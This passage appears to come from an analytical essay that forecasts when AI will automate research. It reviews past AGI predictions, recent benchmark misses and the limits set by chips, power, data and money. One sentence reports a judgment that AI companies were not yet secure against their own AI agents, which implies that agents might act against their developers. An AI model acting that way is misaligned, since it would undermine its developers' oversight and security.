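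By September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the same share for August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. Researcher Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from these figures and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

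At the time of METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. The filtered model's median of February 2027 would be right only if AI went from that level to replacing the whole research staff in about four months. The late-2027 dates allow a year, which seems more realistic if automation continues at its recent pace.

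Diminishing returns could also slow the loop, even with plenty of chips and no human review. The number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so sustaining progress at double speed requires AI to speed up their work by more and more. If the speedup stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow again. Mowshowitz lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among METR's main findings, which suggests that the speedup has so far grown fast enough. But one year of rapid growth is a short period from which to estimate r, and the easiest improvements may soon run out.

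### Weaknesses in the measurements

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Typical estimates of the increase in value were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the typical forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR gave several reasons to suspect that the reported gains were too high.

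Anthropic's surveys have had similar problems. The company used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Experiments are a better test, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR timed experienced developers on tasks with and without AI, and found that they took 19% longer with it. When METR (2026) continued the work with newer tools, the raw results showed some speed-up. But METR was by then paying $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have changed who took part, and its time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, but considered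 its data very weak evidence of the size of the effect.

These problems affect the mid-2028 forecast most, because it extends staff estimates. If those estimates are too high, SAR could come later than mid-2028. METR's 1.9-fold estimate avoids this problem because it uses test scores.

Test scores are objective but cover a narrow range of work. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's models also now get close to full marks on many of the tests, so further improvement is hard to measure.

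AI has recently made exceptional progress on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. That gap does not seem to be growing quickly, which suggests that AI is improving at ordinary research work at roughly the usual pace.

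AI research includes both kinds of work. Anyone can check whether a change makes a training program run faster, and AI can try thousands of such changes. But researchers may not know whether an idea deserves a month of a company's computing power until the month is over. A SAR must judge such ideas as well as the best human researchers do, so the 2027 forecasts depend on this judgment, called research taste, improving about as quickly as the test scores have.

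## How past forecasts have turned out

People often object to forecasts of true AI by pointing out that researchers have predicted it since the 1950s and have always been too early. This argument assumes that earlier forecasters tended to give dates that were too early, and that whatever caused their error also affects today's forecasters. If both assumptions are true, today's dates are probably too early as well.

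### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997. In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite this from his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in context for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs done face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. Simon did forecast something weaker than HLMI, because he did not expect machines to be the cheaper choice for everything. But he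 was wrong that they would be capable of any work, whether the twenty years began in 1960 or 1965.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an explosive development in science led by machines. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate was thus 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970. The 1965 forecast is the easiest of the four to defend, because "more probable than not" allows a large chance of being wrong.

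Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". On any ordinary reading of "generation", that deadline passed in the 1990s. Critics often quote a bolder forecast from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky reportedly expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists other errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", so it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

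Other computer scientists of the period were much more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked more than sixty of them when computers would reach the intelligence of a human adult. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% longer. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at 50 years, or 2022, a longer wait than the median in almost all later surveys. If such a machine arrives in 2030, 58 years after the survey, the median will have been eight years too early.

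Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The famous failed forecasts came from a few prominent people over about fifteen years, rather than from researchers in every decade.

### The collected predictions

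*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The resulting dates were often fifty years apart.

The database gave some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The database gave little support to another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

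Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at this, and others have often repeated the finding. It came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Moravec each appear in both groups, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by type of forecaster:

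| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ, and the people trying to build AGI expected it soonest. The difference does not show which group was right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The predictions are also less independent than you would expect from their number. In the collection Muehlhauser examined, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or a series of interviews one man conducted in 2011 and 2012.

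### Why the failures are all early ones

Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. A forecast of 1990 failed when that year ended, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2150 is too late until someone builds the machine. The 15 failed predictions in the database were therefore bound to be too early, even if half of all forecasters gave dates that were too early and half gave dates that were too late.

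Simon and Minsky were badly overconfident in the 1960s, since their forecasts were wrong by decades. But a list of failed AGI forecasts cannot show whether forecasters as a group tend to predict dates that are too early or too late. Measuring that tendency requires forecasts of events that have since happened, or of quantities measured on a set date, because those forecasts can be wrong in either direction.

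### Forecasts made since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the questions were about AI test scores, and one asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

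| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. But the same progress in language models lies behind all four, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. Unlike Simon, both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

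The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general caution about new technology does not explain these underestimates. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50, and forecasts for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air were also too optimistic. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend on each question.

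In October 2026, Todd scored more recent forecasts, including his own from the LEAP panel, where he had been more optimistic than most. FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, and Astra later did very well on it. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of hard competitive programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
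| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

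Todd blames two habits for his underestimates of AI progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, but when a score doubles at a steady rate, it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. However, he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

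Cotra's forecast also fell between two trends. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a few in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Astra's time horizon of a working week, measured in September with METR's newer tasks, is well above her January median. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 80 hours at the end of the year, so her March guess may have been slightly too high.

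The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, did better on test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%) and too high on a well-known coding test (forecast 88%, result 80.9%). They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion.

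### Mathematics

The largest recorded miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, 21 months later, in September 2026. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among the year's AI-assisted results, along with another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, which was resolved in November.

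Forecasts made in 2025 were closer, but still too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

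Mathematicians were surprised too. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred open problems. Over the next few days, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts collected responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the AI had solved two unrelated problems with a technique from his own work. The technique replaces a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Sauer's example suggests that what looks like a new idea is partly recognizing where a known technique applies.

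In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why dates for AI are so unreliable. They thought people could predict "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, fairly well, but not insight. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a great problem. The mathematical results of 2026 show that an unpredictable event can come decades sooner than almost anyone expects, although sceptics usually take the need for insight as a reason to expect AI later.

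### Where the optimists were too early

Several short-term forecasts by company leaders did not come true on time. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Sixteen months later, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Anthropic said Claude was writing 80% of its own code, and few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does.

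Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to eighteen, or one to three times the stated wait. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI with very powerful capabilities was two to three years away. If Todd's rule also works over longer periods, which nobody has tested, that becomes two to nine years, or between January 2027 and January 2034. The leaders' record is therefore a reason to add some years to their dates, but little reason to add decades.

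The AI 2027 scenario was also too fast, though by less than many critics expected. In August 2026 its creators compared its predictions with events and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that at 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo thought that at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The scenario was least accurate about people and governments. Its creators had expected China to merge its AI projects and give them high priority by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this. They call their prediction of public concern about AI their biggest error, although they wonder whether they chose a bad survey question to measure it. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against organised criminals and disloyal staff, but judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure even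 against their own AI agents. They were about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind, and they underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By November, they estimated that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted.

### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

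Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change. The table gives their median dates for an Automated Coder. The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
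| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030. His model had given December 2028, and he had added more than a year to allow for mistakes he could not identify. He then moved his median about two years later, and afterward back to roughly where it had started. By August 2026 he thought he had been right to add the extra time, and he added some again, though less than before.

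Sceptics could argue from these reversals that the forecasts simply follow the mood of the AI industry, which did swing sharply. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, spent that period preparing an explanation of why forecasts were getting later, and they started getting earlier just as he published it. But the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at its new, faster rate since September 2024, so anyone who followed the index instead of the mood would have had less to revise.

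In December 2025, the group moved its dates later partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI helps with research. METR's evidence from Anthropic later suggested a higher estimate. Forecasters should change their dates when such evidence arrives. The changes were also small compared with the stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Most of the dates he considers possible have stayed the same, which a reader who remembers only "January 2030" would miss.

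### From test scores to general ability

Nearly all scored AI forecasts are about tests or revenue. People who organise forecasts and want results within a few years need questions with clear answers, such as what score an AI will get on a test. But AI also improves fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check, so forecasters may have underestimated progress on tests much more than progress towards running a business or learning a job.

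The revenue figures partly answer this concern, because customers mostly pay for help with ordinary work. They also show the danger of extending a trend uncritically. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would equal world GDP by early 2028. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of world GDP, which helps explain how revenue could grow faster than most forecasters expected while the economy looked much the same. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but this doesn't help to choose between AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2060, since people on both sides predicted it.

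The 2022 tournament is little help with that choice either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far and their views about long-term risks. The next questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

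The history of computer chess is the best reason not to infer too much from AI's success in mathematics. According to an account Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue mastered chess but could do nothing else. The systems that solved mathematics problems in 2026 differ because the same kind of model also writes software, holds conversations and, much less well, does some office work.

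Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic about AI was when it solved a Millennium Prize problem. He objects to people who now say that they always expected this and will change their minds only after the next achievement. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who named that threshold and then dropped it, but it does not apply to someone whose doubts were always about physical work or long, loosely specified jobs.

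Today's forecasters get feedback that Simon, Good and Minsky did not. Armstrong and Sotala explained that experts judge badly without it, and nobody in the 1960s could check a forecast of human-level AI before its date arrived. Forecasters now see new test results every few months and can correct their estimates of how fast AI is improving, as Todd and Cotra did. But they have had no feedback on how high those results must go before a machine can do everything a person can. They are still guessing at that threshold, much as Simon was, and could be wrong in either direction.

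## Delays from limits on chips, power, money and adoption

A forecaster who guesses the right threshold for true AI can still predict its arrival too early if progress slows. AI developers need more chips, electricity, data and money every year, and voters or governments may stop them from building. Sceptics often cite slow adoption as another obstacle, but it delays AGI only under some definitions.

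### What a shortage of computing power would cost

The length of a delay depends on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms. Effective compute is the product of the two, so the time it takes to grow by a factor G is:

years needed = log(G) / log(c × a)

Here c is the yearly growth in computing power and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose that AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so c is 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a is about 6. The paper puts the results of many tests on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

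With these figures, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and reaches the target in 2.9 years. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, reaching the target would take 5.1 years, a delay of a little over two years.

The table applies the formula to milder limits. The last column assumes slower algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI had measured when Crox checked Cotra's assumptions.

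| Yearly growth in computing power | What could hold it to this rate | Years needed, algorithms improving sixfold | Years needed, algorithms improving threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Nothing, recent growth continues | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 2.5-fold | The company's share of the world's AI chips stops rising | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 1.43-fold | Its spending stops rising | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 1.33-fold | Its electricity supply stops rising | 4.4 | 6.6 |
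| None | It gets no more computing power at all | 5.1 | 8.4 |

A one-off loss of chips causes much less delay than slower growth does. If a company lost half its chips overnight and then carried on growing 24-fold a year, it would reach the target less than three months late.

### Whether algorithms would keep improving

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to the idea that progress could continue without more chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, so training compute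 grew by at most 3.2-fold a year between GPT-3 and these Claude models.

But a developer uses most of its chips for other things, such as serving customers and running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock in January at the equivalent of 15 million H100s. At that rate, they could together perform 10^26 operations in less than five hours. Anthropic's spending on computing, which includes this other work, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

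The 5.1-year figure is optimistic because Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress while researchers were getting more computing power for experiments every year. Under a freeze, researchers could not increase the number of experiments they ran, even as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Some improvements also prove their value only in very large training runs, which nobody could do during a freeze. If the freeze cut the yearly algorithmic gain from sixfold to threefold, the target would move from 2.9 years away to 8.4.

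Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because they also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes a sixth as much computation to train as it did a year earlier, researchers can train six times as many on the same chips. This helps most with ideas that they can test on small models. No leading developer has had to work for years with a fixed stock of chips, so the delay from a freeze could fall anywhere in this range, or beyond it if progress in algorithms slowed even more.

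### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It can't keep doing so if sales grow only 2.5-fold a year. Each year's sales add to everything sold before, so the stock's growth rate will fall toward that of sales as the surge of 2023 recedes.

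OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, which can't last either. A company that has a tenth of the world's AI computing power now, and quadruples its own each year while the total grows 2.5-fold, would need all of it in just under five years. Its growth would slow well before then, since other companies want chips too. If that slowdown happened immediately, the delay would be about six months with fast algorithmic progress and ten months with slow progress, as the second row of the table shows.

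Chip manufacturing is a harder limit. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. The rest of the growth in computing power has to come from better designs and from factories switching to AI chips from other products, which they can do only once. New factories take years to build. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more. Memory is also scarce. The developer Alderson notes that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and he expects shortages to get worse until new factories open in 2028.

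The shortage is visible in prices. The cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026.

Customers compete with researchers for these chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year in May, while the capacity to produce it grew 3.4-fold. Both figures are rough, and the second may be too low for AI agents. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. Demand still appears to be growing about twice as fast as the capacity for running agents. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to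 smaller ones. A company could also move chips from research to paying customers, which would slow its experiments but earn money for more chips later.

### Electricity

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Developers have so far found enough electricity to keep expanding. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year.

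If new power became unavailable, developers could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, a company with no additional electricity would reach the 10,000-fold target in 4.4 years, a delay of a year and a half. This is an extreme case because it assumes the company gets no new power station, gas turbine or grid connection for more than four years.

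### Training data

Language models learn from text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a date in the middle of that range. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Developers usually use four times the computing power to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. If a developer's training runs grew fourfold each year from that starting point, it would need nearly 300 trillion tokens by about 2028 and would run out of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text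 up to four times is almost as useful as training on new text. Repetition would postpone the limit by two years.

Reaching the limit would not stop training, but each extra unit of computing power would bring a smaller improvement. There was no sign of this by the end of 2026. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. Kaplan's article shows this loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to 机器之心 it was markedly lower for a model Anthropic was running internally in November.

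Developers also now depend less on human text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training material, though this works best where a computer can check the answer. A shortage of data would therefore delay an automated programmer less than a system that must do every job.

### Money

Money also limits how much computing AI companies can use. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending has recently grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, a little over three years earlier, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Anthropic therefore can't keep quadrupling its spending every year for long unless investment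 across the industry speeds up.

A fall in AI companies' share prices would slow AI only if companies then found it harder to raise money and ordered fewer chips for the following years, because the chips already in data centres would stay there. A company that had already raised $80 billion could pay for two years of computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but for less than one year if its spending kept quadrupling.

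In the longer run, revenue from customers has to cover the investment. Wiblin calculates that AI companies and their suppliers were investing about $600 billion in 2026, and that the new data centres would need to bring in roughly the same amount each year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. If that tripled in a year, it would reach $600 billion, but investment would probably have risen by then. Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so the revenue is not coming from selling at a loss.

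If investors lost patience and spending stayed flat, a company could buy more computing power as prices fell. If prices fell at their historical rate of 30% a year, the same money would buy 1.43 times as much each year, and the target would be 4.3 years away instead of 2.9. The delay would be longer if chips stayed as scarce as they were in 2026. A crash that forced spending down would delay it even more, but existing chips would keep running, and bankrupt companies' chips would probably go to whoever could use them.

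### Local opposition

Residents of some American towns have opposed new data centres because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Such opposition could slow AI more in the United States than anywhere else, because most new AI computing power is there. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the country has received 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022, compared with about 10% for China. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can look for a site in another town, state or country. The project is usually delayed while the developer finds a new site and a new grid connection.

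If opposition made every new data centre six months late, a developer whose computing power was growing fourfold a year would always have half of what it had planned. Like the company that lost half its chips, it would reach the 10,000-fold target less than three months late, because algorithms would keep improving. State or national restrictions could cause a longer delay, since they would slow growth as well as postpone it. The table suggests that such restrictions would have to be severe to delay the target by more than a couple of years, unless they also slowed research into algorithms.

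### Deliberate slowdown

A company can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (getting an AI to act as its developers intend). He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

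Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project's model. In the median simulation, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the model it trains in January can use everything its researchers have learned since November. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic its lead over a competitor and still make almost no difference to when somebody builds a TED-AI.

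Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. This acts directly on the feedback loop in AI research, because it lengthens every turn of the loop. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
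| 60- to 90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row generously assumes that companies would apply the rule to every small improvement. Both rows come from the model that failed to predict the 2026 acceleration, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different rule, under which each company would commit to certain levels of pretraining loss and not train past one until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

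The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement, and thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The measures Anthropic has adopted would hardly change a forecast of 2027 for SAR, whereas under an enforced international pause the date would depend on when governments ended it.

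### Adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing new methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Invention can be fast while the other two stages take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work and people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took almost forty years to benefit much from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

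Self-driving cars show how far apart the stages can be. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In 2009, Google started the self-driving project now called Waymo. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By early 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week, but only in a few US metropolitan areas.

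For most of this long wait, from 1995 to 2020, the cars could not handle rare situations such as a police officer directing traffic, so no company could safely have sold them as replacements for drivers. Only the years since 2020 are evidence of how slowly a working product spreads. Waymo has to buy each car, prepare for each city and get permission from regulators. An AI that does office work needs no cars and far fewer permits, so it could spread much faster, though employers would still have to decide what to trust it with.

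Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their argument in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely, and the history of electricity is little help with that question.

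Slow adoption would not delay HLMI, SAR or most of the other milestones, since they concern what a machine can do. It would delay Cotra's transformative AI, because AI has to be used to transform the world. It would also delay full automation of labour if that includes economic deployment, as Sarma and colleagues assume.

LEAP's definition falls in between, because the system must be for sale. A company could hold back such a system for safety reasons or keep it for its own research. By December 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased internal models, the latest considerably more capable than anything it sold. If SAR first appears in an unreleased system, AGI by LEAP's definition could come months or years later, even if that system already meets the standard for office work.

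Adoption can still affect the other milestones through its effect on revenue. Developers are buying chips because they expect customers will soon pay several times as much as they do now. If employers adopt AI as slowly as factory owners adopted electricity, revenue will fall short and spending on computing power will level off. In the worked example, even a milestone that requires no adoption would then arrive 1.4 years later, or 2.6 years later if algorithms improve only threefold a year.

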